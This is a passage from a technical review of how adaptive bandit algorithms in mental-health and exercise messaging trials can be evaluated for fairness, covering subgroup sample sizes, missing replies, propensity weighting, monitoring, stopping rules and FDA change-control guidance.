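*Using Adaptive Bandit Experiments to Increase and Investigate Engagement in Mental Health* (Kumar, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an eight-week texting programme for 1,100 people, which the researchers ran with Mental Health America, a large non-profit. For each set of messages, three bandit algorithms decided whether to explain the purpose of an exercise, whether to include a link and which of four kinds of interaction to use. The main reward was the user's rating of how helpful the messages were, from 1 to 5, rescaled to 0 to 1. The system could also count clicks on the link.

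The algorithms received up to 12 facts about the user, including mood, energy, a psychological distress score and whether the user had interacted with the service in the last 48 hours. They explored by Thompson sampling. The system also made about half of all choices at random, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same users.

Kumar and colleagues received 813 ratings for 8,521 choices, all from 230 people. The other 870 users, four in five, never rated a message. For the decision whether to include a link, the average rating was 0.76 when the algorithm chose and 0.68 when the choice was random, a difference of about a third of a point on the original scale. Links raised ratings, but the algorithm included one in 57% of the rated cases, compared with 50% under random choice, which accounts for less than a tenth of the gain. The rest came from matching messages to users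 or from chance differences in who replied.

Kumar and colleagues compared average ratings by mood and by recent activity. The algorithm's advantage was smaller among people who had not recently used the service, but the researchers did not report whether the algorithm sent these people different messages. They left fairness measures to future work, citing the rule against favouring a weaker option and the method for equalizing average reward between groups of users.

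Their simulations show why such measures are harder to apply once an algorithm has adapted. Experiments with 1,000 simulated people detected the effect of mood on ratings every time under random assignment, but only 47% of the time under Thompson sampling. The algorithm had sent most people in a good mood one message and most people in a low mood the other, so few people in different moods had received the same message. A comparison between ethnic groups would have the same problem if the algorithm had mostly sent them different messages.

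Subgroups can respond differently to the same wording. Liu, Patil and colleagues (*Framing Helper Therapy to Support User Engagement*, 2026) studied 3,817 users of Mental Health America's public texting service, which asked each user to write a supportive message to a peer. The service chose the wording at random, not with a learning algorithm. Asking users to write to "someone like you" who was depressed drew as many messages overall as asking them to write to "someone who is depressed". But the "someone like you" wording raised the share who wrote by 9.5 percentage points among Black, Indigenous and other users of colour, which implies a fall of about 3.5 points among everyone else.

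A bandit algorithm without data on race would have rated these two wordings equally and chosen between them roughly at random. Liu and colleagues estimated effects within each subgroup but did not test whether the effects differed between subgroups. They also did not measure symptoms after people signed up, so they could not tell whether writing a message helped anyone.

### When a user stops replying

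If the reward is a reply, a severely depressed person who never replies yields a reward of 0 whatever the algorithm sends, so choosing better messages can increase the reward only from people who sometimes reply.

Using mood ratings instead of replies does not solve the problem, because people who don't reply give no rating. Suppose a service sends one message a day to 100 users. Eighty have mild symptoms and reply 80% of the time, and 20 have severe symptoms and reply 20% of the time. Each day the service receives 64 ratings from the mild group and four from the severe group. If it needs 200 ratings from a group to find which message works better for that group, it will take about three days for the mild group and 50 days for the severe group, which is most of a 60-day programme. If the service does not know who has severe symptoms, it will learn mainly what suits the mild group and send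 that to everybody.

StayWell also shows that replies can be a poor measure of recovery. The control group answered the most mood questions, but its symptoms fell by about as much as the other groups' did. An algorithm rewarded for replies would have learned to stop sending tips, even though there was no evidence that stopping them helped people recover.

Step counts don't require a reply, but they too are incomplete when a person leaves the phone by the bed or closes the app. DIAMANTE lost an average of 20 days of step data per person. The algorithm may also treat a missing or low count as evidence that a message failed, even though the person never saw the message.

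*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) lists the choice of reward and missing values among five main challenges for bandit algorithms in digital health trials. Ignoring rounds with missing replies can make the algorithm prefer the worse message. Suppose message A lifts half its recipients to a mood of 7 and leaves the other half at 3, while message B leaves everyone at 5.5. People at 7 reply 90% of the time and people at 3 reply 20% of the time. Of every 100 people who get A, 45 report a 7 and 10 report a 3, for an average of 6.3. The true average is 5, so B is better, but the algorithm will settle on A. Average mood is then half a point lower in every round than it would be with B, and half the recipients are worse off, most of whom don't reply.

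Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome*, correct this bias with information that the service always has, such as whether the person used the app after the message. They estimate the average reward of message a as

$$\mu_a = \sum_m P(m \mid a)\;\mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid m, a, \text{reply}\right]$$

where Y is the mood rating and m is the additional information. The algorithm averages the ratings separately for each value of m, then weights each average by the share of all recipients with that value, including those who did not reply. If app use separates the two halves in the example, the estimate for A is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 3 = 5, which is correct. Mahrooghi and colleagues prove that an algorithm that ignores such information can have regret that grows in proportion to T.

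The correction assumes that, among people with the same app use, average mood is the same for those who reply and those who don't. If low mood makes people stop replying even when their app use is the same, the estimate will still be too high. Mahrooghi and colleagues handle that case with a different assumption about why people don't reply.

Research on whether severely depressed people are more likely to stop responding is mixed. Matcham, Leightley and colleagues (2022), in *Remote Assessment of Disease and Relapse in Major Depressive Disorder (RADAR-MDD)*, followed 623 people with recurrent depression and found no link between how severe people's symptoms were at the start and how much data they supplied. *The Feasibility of Implementing Remote Measurement Technologies in Psychological Treatment for Depression* reports that among 66 people in therapy, those with more anxiety were more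 likely to drop out, but those with more severe depression were not.

Two other studies did link worse depression to lower participation. In *Smartphone-Based Self-Monitoring in First Episode Psychosis*, people with worse depressive symptoms completed fewer assessments on their phones. In *Temporal interaction of suicidal ideations and behaviors with loneliness*, a study of 20 people with persistent depression, the seven who did not finish started with an average depression score of 40, compared with 29 for those who did. The participants in all four studies had agreed to regular monitoring, so they were probably more willing to respond than the users of a public texting service. A service would therefore have to find out which of its own users stop replying.

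### Google's exercise trial

A much larger trial tested a similar algorithm on Fitbit users who had not signed up for help with their mental health. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google, enrolled 13,463 American adults who reported walking fewer than 8,000 steps a day. For 60 days, one group received no additional messages. The others received a daily message encouraging exercise, chosen either at random, by a fixed rule based on a survey of what stopped each person from exercising, or by a contextual bandit algorithm.

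The algorithm chose among six themes and two times of day. Its reward was the relative change in a person's steps over the next 24 hours from their usual level before the trial. An extra 500 steps therefore counted as 0.25 for somebody who usually walked 2,000 steps and 0.07 for somebody who usually walked 7,000. Like Nash welfare, this reward favours people who start with very little. The context included age, gender, education, type of area, survey answers, recent steps and the share of step data that was missing.

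To explore, the algorithm sometimes ignored its prediction and picked an option at random. Lee and colleagues report a setting of 0.7 or 0.8 but describe it inconsistently. By their definition, the algorithm chose at random 70% to 80% of the time, but they also say that a lower setting means more exploration, which suggests 20% to 30%.

The table shows how many more steps a day the algorithm's group gained than each other group.

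| Compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | +296 | +210 |
| Random messages | +218 | +147 |
| Fixed rule | +238 | +135 |

All three differences were statistically significant in the first month. In the second month, only the difference from the group without messages was significant, and that was not one of the trial's primary comparisons. Lee and colleagues suggest that the effect faded because the reward covered only one day and did not account for lasting habits. A gain of 210 steps is about 4% of what participants walked before the trial.

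Women made up 86% of the people analysed, and Lee and colleagues do not break down the effects by gender, age, education or type of area. Usual steps, weight and age influenced the algorithm's predictions most, so its choices may have differed between older and younger people, but the messages chosen are reported only for the group as a whole. Messages about using the surroundings, such as stairs or pavements, got the worst ratings, partly because some users had none nearby. The fixed rule sent many of these messages because it targeted the obstacles that people had reported.

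### Which fairness questions the trials can answer

Because the trials assigned people or messages at random, researchers can use them to check whether an algorithm helped a subgroup more than random messages did. They have done this by symptom severity in StayWell, by whether people were recruited in clinics or online in DIAMANTE, and by mood and recent activity in Kumar and colleagues' programme, where they compared only ratings. StayWell and DIAMANTE also recorded race, gender and education, so researchers could compare those subgroups too, although some would be too small for a firm answer.

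The published results do not show whether an algorithm sent different messages to different subgroups. The researchers could check this without a new trial, because they have records of the messages each person received. A difference would not necessarily be unfair, since the best wording can vary between subgroups, as it seemed to among Mental Health America's users.

The trials only partly show how exploration burdened users. The random group in StayWell did nothing but explore, and its depression scores fell by about as much as the control group's, so trying out tips seems to have done little harm on average. StayWell's algorithm learned separately about each person, so nobody received a worse tip for the sake of someone else. Google's algorithm pooled everyone's data, so some users may have borne more of the exploration than others, but Lee and colleagues did not measure this.

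The main results would not show whether an algorithm served people badly if they stopped taking part or provided too little data. StayWell's symptom results leave out the 54 people who texted "STOP" and another 172 who did not complete the final survey. DIAMANTE left out nine people with too little step data. Google's trial excluded 1,511 people for the same reason and analysed only 57% of those who enrolled, although the article gives the figure as 68%.

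None of the trials imposed a fairness condition, so they also provide no estimate of the price of fairness in symptoms, steps or ratings.

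## What a fairness evaluation in mental health requires

Researchers could avoid the gaps in the StayWell and DIAMANTE results by planning a fairness evaluation before a trial begins. Two frameworks can guide such a plan. *Foundations for fairness in digital health apps* (Buda, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2022) sets out a seven-step audit and applies it to Foundations, a wellbeing app from Koa Health. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) arranges evidence in six rungs: a sensible definition of the problem, past records that can support a comparison, an estimate of the benefit, tests of what could go wrong, a study with real patients, and monitoring after launch. Zhao mainly argues that a high score on past records is not evidence that an algorithm will improve care.

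An evaluation of a bandit algorithm must also account for exploration, which affects who bears the losses and what the data can show. Most methods for this come from work outside mental health, including programs that help people travel to court or remind them to brush their teeth.

### Choosing what to compare

Evaluators first have to decide what should be equal. Zhao lists equality of action, opportunity, benefit and health outcome, and notes that they lead to different policies when help is scarce. Suppose a service can make 100 supportive calls, at most one per person. It has 100 users with mild depression, whose average symptom score is 9, and 100 with severe depression, whose average is 15. A call lowers a mild user's score by 1 point and a severe user's by 3. Equalizing the number of calls would give each group 50. Equalizing total benefit would give the mild group 75 calls and the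 severe group 25. Bringing the two average scores as close together as possible would give the severe group all 100.

A service that learns as it goes must also decide whether to compare regret across groups and whether its earliest users need protection, because equal results at the end do not guarantee equal regret or protect early users.

In Buda and colleagues' audit, the auditors first establish what the system is for and whether the recorded outcome is the real target or a convenient proxy. They then describe the users, choose which groups to protect and which fairness measure to use, calculate it, interpret the result and reduce any bias they find. For Foundations, they gave priority to women and also examined age, employment, income and region of origin. They considered only categories that at least 10% of participants had reported, which left out the smallest groups.

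They evaluated the app as a whole with the WHO-5, a five-question wellbeing scale from 0 to 100. They counted people who gained more than 10 points in four weeks separately from people who fell to a lower band of the scale. Counting harm separately matters because averages can hide it. If everyone in one group improves by 2 points, while in another group 80% improve by 4 and 20% get worse by 6, both groups improve by 2 points on average.

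The bands are a poor measure of harm. They divide at 28 and 50, so a person who drops from 52 to 48 counts as having got worse, while one who drops from 100 to 52 does not. People who start in the lowest band cannot drop to a lower one, so the measure misses any harm to the users in the worst condition. A better measure would count any large fall in a person's score.

Recommendations can also harm patients by burdening them. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* that a recommendation can tire patients and make them less likely to follow later ones, whether or not they act on it. An evaluation should therefore measure symptoms, deterioration and burden as well as engagement. The audit of Foundations used only clicks to evaluate its recommender.

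### Setting the exchange rate openly

Any service that aims for both total benefit and equality trades one against the other at some rate, even if nobody has written it down. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) shows how to make that rate explicit and build it into a bandit algorithm. Its example is a programme that pays for clients of a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, to travel to court. Clients who miss a court date may be arrested and jailed.

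The cheapest way to raise attendance is to pay for rides where each dollar does the most good, which favours people who live near the courthouse. Vietnamese clients tend to live farther away. With a budget of $80,000, the office would spend an average of $7.40 on each white client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client. To reduce such gaps, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give each policy π the score

$$U(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \sum_g \lambda_g \left| c_g(\pi) - c(\pi) \right|$$

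where r is the value of the result, $c_g$ is the average spending on a member of group g, c is the average spending on everyone, and $\lambda_g$ is the exchange rate. In their main simulation, r is 1 if the client attends and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.004. A one-dollar gap between a group's spending and the average therefore counts as much as four missed court dates per thousand clients.

To find out what rate people would choose, the researchers surveyed 136 Americans, matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Respondents read about an imaginary area with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents lived farther from the courthouse. They then chose among options that traded attendance against the share of rides going to Black clients. Most gave up some attendance to provide more rides to Black clients. On average, both Democrats and Republicans preferred to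 give Black clients about half the rides, but individuals within each party disagreed widely. Setting the rate at the average would therefore go against the preferences of many respondents.

The algorithm estimates how much each kind of help raises a client's chance of attending. It then finds the policy with the highest score within the budget, chooses help for the next client, and updates its estimates. In 2,000 simulated runs with 1,000 clients each, versions based on UCB and Thompson sampling had much less regret than a trial with fixed random assignment and learned good policies sooner.

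The penalty narrowed the spending gap but did not close it. Without the penalty, UCB spent $3.36 less on the average Vietnamese client than the $5 average for everyone, and the penalty reduced that shortfall to $2.21. For Thompson sampling, the shortfall fell from $2.19 to $1.21. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues chose the rate of 0.004 instead of deriving it from the survey.

A mental health service could estimate how much average improvement people would give up for a smaller gap between groups by asking patients and clinicians to choose between pairs of policies. Suppose policy P improves the symptoms of the majority (80% of users) by 3.0 points and those of a minority by 1.0, while policy Q improves them by 2.6 and 2.1. Moving from P to Q lowers the average improvement from 2.6 to 2.5 points but narrows the gap from 2.0 to 0.5. Anyone who prefers Q is therefore willing to give up at least 0.067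 points of average improvement for each point by which the gap narrows. Choices between more pairs would give a more precise estimate.

Patients and clinicians may also disagree about what counts as a benefit. In the master's thesis *Balancing Stakeholder Needs in Adolescent mHealth Personalization using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li (2026) notes that adolescents may want an app to be enjoyable and undemanding, while clinicians care more about whether they use it regularly and find it useful. Using data from 317 participants in an earlier study, Li computed a set of policies in which none could do better on one goal without doing worse on another. In simulation, no policy that pursued a single goal improved every outcome compared with an app that did not personalize, but letting each user choose among three policies from the set did. Users can then choose their own balance between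 enjoyment and usefulness, but their choices cannot settle how much help one user should get relative to another.

### Enough people in each subgroup

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' bounds on trial size are the same with and without the fairness penalty, because researchers can calculate a spending gap exactly from the policy. But a service that wants equal improvement in symptoms has to estimate how much each group improves, which can take far more people than finding out whether the service works on average.

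A *standardized effect* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 between two arms at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs this many people in each arm:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 390$$

Detecting an average effect of 0.2 takes about 785 people in total. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between the effects in two equal subgroups takes about four times as many, roughly 3,140. Each subgroup has only half the participants, which doubles the variance of its estimated effect, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. If one subgroup makes up only 10% of participants, the trial needs about 8,700 people. Neither StayWell nor DIAMANTE was nearly that large.

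The 610 participants in the Foundations audit were all students at the London School of Economics in a four-week trial, and two of the trial's four groups had the app. Among app users who were unemployed and not looking for work, 22% fell to a lower wellbeing band, compared with 7% of other app users, but the 22% was only six of 27 people. Buda and colleagues made 18 comparisons for improvement and 18 for deterioration. Three of the 36 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. None remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests, and they concluded that the app had no disparate impact.

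The data are too weak for that conclusion. The odds ratio for deterioration in women compared with other participants was 1.80 (p = 0.36), which could be a chance result or a serious harm. As Zhao puts it, "a noisy parity result is not evidence of equal effect." Even the direction is uncertain, because the wording suggests that women did worse, but the article calculates its odds ratio for unemployed participants the opposite way round. The comparisons also cover only people who had the app, so they cannot separate its effect from changes that would have happened anyway.

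Publishing an interval for each subgroup avoids this mistake. *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (2025) reports intervals by age, sex and race for a learned health policy. It recalculates each group's average on 500 random resamples of the data to show how much the average could vary, and labels the comparisons as descriptive. But it counts people of unknown sex as men, which could hide or create a difference between the sexes.

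A trial can also explore more in the subgroups where more data are needed. Gan and colleagues do this while guaranteeing each treatment a minimum share in every subgroup. Their algorithm estimates which mix of treatments would identify the best one fastest in each subgroup and assigns treatments at random in those proportions. It stops when the chance of choosing the wrong treatment, averaged over subgroups in proportion to their size, is below a set limit. They prove that the guarantee multiplies the number of people needed by at most one over the smallest guaranteed share, or 20 for a 5% share. In a simulation with ten treatments and ten subgroups, the algorithm needed 170 people with a 1% guarantee and 115 without it. Both numbers are small because the simulated treatments differed greatly, and a trial of text messages is unlikely to find such large differences.

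A limit on the average error, weighted by subgroup size, leaves small subgroups unprotected. If the limit is 5%, a subgroup that makes up 4% of participants could get the wrong recommendation every time and the guarantee would still hold. A mental health trial would need a separate limit for each subgroup, and would have to recruit longer for the smallest.

*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* describes a way to personalize with limited data. The algorithm pulls its estimates towards zero, most strongly those that depend on combinations of traits. This stops it from reacting to chance patterns in small groups, but it also means that the algorithm will treat a small group much like everyone else until that group has enough data to show a difference.

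### Keeping the data usable

An adaptive algorithm distorts the records that evaluators rely on. Suppose a message works half the time, and a service tries it once, then a second time only if the first succeeds. The recorded success rate will be 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time, and 100% a quarter of the time. The average recorded rate is 37.5%, below the true rate of 50%, because the service stops after a first failure and so never records later successes that would raise the rate.

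Inverse propensity weighting can correct this. Li, Raymond and Bergman used it to estimate results for job applicants, but they had to estimate each applicant's chance of an interview. A bandit algorithm can record the exact probability of every choice it makes.

For example, suppose eight people use a service, four with mild symptoms and four with severe ones. The algorithm sends message A with a probability of 0.75 to mild users and 0.25 to severe users, and otherwise sends B. These four people received A:

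| Symptoms | Chance of receiving A | Improvement | Weight | Weighted improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.75 | 7 | 1.33 | 9.33 |
| Mild | 0.75 | 6 | 1.33 | 8.00 |
| Mild | 0.75 | 5 | 1.33 | 6.67 |
| Severe | 0.25 | 2 | 4.00 | 8.00 |

Each user who received A is weighted by one divided by their probability of receiving it, so the one severe user who received A counts for all four severe users. The unweighted average improvement among the four users who received A is 20/4 = 5. The weighted improvements add up to 32, and dividing by all eight users gives 4, which is the average improvement if everyone had received A.

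Suppose the other four people, one mild and three severe, received B, and B improves mild users by 5 points and severe users by 4. B's ordinary average is 4.25, which makes it look worse than A, but its weighted average is 4.5, so B is better. The ordinary averages are misleading because A went mostly to mild users, who improve more whichever treatment they receive.

Very small probabilities make the method unreliable. If a severe user had a 1% chance of receiving A, that person would have a weight of 100 and could determine the whole result. The *effective sample size* measures this problem. It is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, which is 3 for the four people in the table. Zhao recommends reporting it. If every message has at least a 10% chance of being sent, no weight can exceed 10.

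For this reason, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, advise keeping the probabilities away from 0 and 1. The minimum probability must apply within each subgroup. If a service sends B to 20% of users overall but never to older ones, no weighting of the data can be used to estimate how B would affect older users. The minimum also lowers the average benefit, as any guaranteed share of rounds does.

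Weighting corrects for how the algorithm chose the messages but not for who replied. If severely depressed people stop answering, evaluators will need to follow up a sample of them by other means. Even with the right weights, ordinary confidence intervals can be wrong for data collected adaptively, so the analysis needs methods designed for such data.

### Testing in simulation

Changing an algorithm during a registered trial usually undermines the trial, so Trella and colleagues tested theirs in simulation before using it in Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth. They advise building a simulator that reproduces existing data as closely as possible, then making versions in which people differ more, their responses change over time, or the data are noisier. They had no records of how people responded to the app's messages, so experts supplied a range of plausible effects.

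They recommend reporting the average reward, how it changes over time, and the 25th percentile of users' average rewards, which indicates how well the algorithm serves the worst-off users. But the 25th percentile can miss a poorly served group that makes up less than a quarter of users. If 80 users in 100 average a reward of 5 and the other 20 average 1, the 25th percentile is still 5, while the average over the worst-off quarter is 1.8.

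Pulick and colleagues report a measure of this kind, the average regret in the worst cases. Their algorithm tracks each patient's capacity to engage, which may rise or fall after a recommendation and after the patient follows it. It sometimes recommends less now so that the patient will do more later. They tested it on synthetic patients built from a trial that encouraged office workers to sit less. Its worst-case regret was a half to a third of the next best algorithm's, although simpler methods worked well enough for some kinds of patient.

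The model assumes that patients answer every daily check-in, which people with severe depression may not do. A simulation for a mental health service should therefore include groups who reply less often, respond to different messages or stop taking part, and report results for each group.

### Monitoring during use

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong in two trials that ran in 2023 and 2024. Oralytics enrolled 79 dental patients in Los Angeles, and MiWaves, which aimed to reduce cannabis use, enrolled 122 people aged 18 to 25. In both, an algorithm decided twice a day whether to send each person a prompt.

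The researchers sorted possible faults into three levels. Red faults, such as sending far too many prompts, harm participants' experience or the scientific value of the data. Yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or choosing properly. Green faults need documenting so that later analysis can account for them. Each system also had fallbacks. If the MiWaves algorithm could not make a choice, the software sent a prompt with probability 0.5. If it could not learn from new data, it kept using its last working rules.

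Early in the Oralytics trial, staff noticed that very few people had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but another part of the system had sent some participants blank schedules. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants but the algorithm's records were not updated, and one person received the choice intended for another. Both algorithms also crashed. The checks for too many or too few prompts, and for probabilities outside their limits, never found a problem.

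These checks detect software faults, and the main article describes no checks that compare subgroups. An algorithm could run without faults and still serve one group badly. Zhao recommends monitoring the choices an algorithm makes and the outcomes for each subgroup, as well as staff overrides and changes in data quality. MiWaves emailed staff a daily summary of how often each participant had received a prompt over the past week. A similar summary by age or language would be a simple way to show whether the algorithm was neglecting a group.

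Frequent checks will raise false alarms. Checking six subgroups weekly for eight weeks takes 48 tests, of which two or three would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The team should therefore decide in advance which differences call for action and how much evidence it needs before acting.

Monitoring also depends on recording who belongs to each group. To protect privacy, Koa Health does not collect gender, age or similar data from Foundations' ordinary users, and plans to look for bias in trials instead. Buda and colleagues acknowledge that this can delay finding bias. A trial may also exclude the people most at risk. Oralytics and MiWaves both required English and a smartphone, and Oralytics also required home Wi-Fi, so neither could show how its service would work for people who did not meet its requirements.

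### Limits that no reward can override

Zhao warns against representing a forbidden outcome only as a large negative reward, because the algorithm may accept a higher risk of that outcome in return for other rewards. Suppose a service subtracts 100 from the reward whenever a user in crisis cannot reach a human. If a message raises the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points, its expected penalty is 0.1. The algorithm will still choose the message if greater engagement adds 0.2 to the expected reward.

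The route to a human therefore has to be outside the algorithm's control. Every user should be able to see it at all times, and a report of suicidal thoughts should reach trained staff whatever the algorithm predicts. The service should never withhold the route at random to learn whether it helps. Evaluators should test it separately for each group, because Spanish speakers, for example, might wait much longer for a reply than English speakers.

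Other limits can set how many messages a person receives and when the algorithm must hand a decision to a clinician. Zhao recommends that uncertainty determine whether an algorithm acts, gathers more information or defers to a human, and that researchers state who has the authority to intervene.

A service also needs to set stopping rules in advance, as Ware's trial of ECMO did. Suppose 10% of users would normally get worse over a month, and the service stops the algorithm for a subgroup of 50 people if at least ten of them get worse. This rule would cause a false alarm about 2.5% of the time, but if the algorithm doubled the risk to 20%, the rule would catch the increase only 56% of the time. With 200 people and a threshold of 29, the false-alarm rate would be similar and the rule would catch the increase about 98% of the time. For small groups, a service may have to accept more false alarms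 or have clinicians review each case of deterioration.

After a stop, users should still get support, such as a fixed schedule of clinician-approved messages. Buda and colleagues suggest three levels of severity for deciding what to do about a disparity. The most serious is harm to a group, or no benefit for a group in danger. The second is a much smaller benefit for a vulnerable or large group, and the third is a small difference on some fairness measure. They say the service should tell affected users about any disparity that remains.

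### What regulators ask of software that keeps learning

A medical device that changes itself every night is hard to regulate under a system that approves one version at a time. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this with change control plans. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer describe its planned changes, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their possible effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

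According to the National Law Review, which discussed an earlier version of the FDA guidance, a plan can cover automatic software changes, which would include a bandit algorithm's updates. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, write that the plan should state whether changes are automatic or manual, whether they apply to all devices or only some, and how often they happen. Changes outside the plan may need a new submission. The guidance is not legally binding and covers only devices that the FDA reviews, so it does not apply to a texting service that is not a medical device.

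When the FDA announced the earlier version, it said that digital health technologies should meet the needs of diverse populations, which is a goal without a test. A manufacturer could add a test by including minimum probabilities, subgroup comparisons and stopping rules in its plan. The rules are still developing for services that generate messages with a language model instead of choosing them from a fixed set. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess the risks of such devices and monitor them after release.

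### Which steps researchers have carried out

Researchers have tried every part of this evaluation in some form, but mostly outside mental health or only in simulation.

| Step | Where researchers have tried it | What the mental health studies still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing wellbeing and harm by subgroup | Foundations audit | Larger groups and a comparison with people who did not have the app |
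| Eliciting an exchange rate | Court-travel survey | A survey of patients, and a service that uses the answer |
| Guaranteeing data from each subgroup | Simulations and past trial records | A trial with such a guarantee |
| Keeping a minimum chance for each option | MiWaves and Oralytics; Mental Health America's programme made half its choices at random | A published comparison of the messages each subgroup received |
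| Testing before launch | Oralytics | Simulated groups that differ in how often they reply |
| Monitoring during use | MiWaves and Oralytics | Regular checks by subgroup |
| Setting limits outside the reward | Checks on prompts and probabilities in MiWaves and Oralytics | Published tests of how well a crisis route serves each subgroup |

Some of these gaps would cost little to close. A survey about exchange rates could be as small as the one about court travel, though it should include people who have stopped using such services. Testing whether an algorithm relieves depression equally well in two subgroups is much more expensive because it needs thousands of participants who keep reporting their symptoms.
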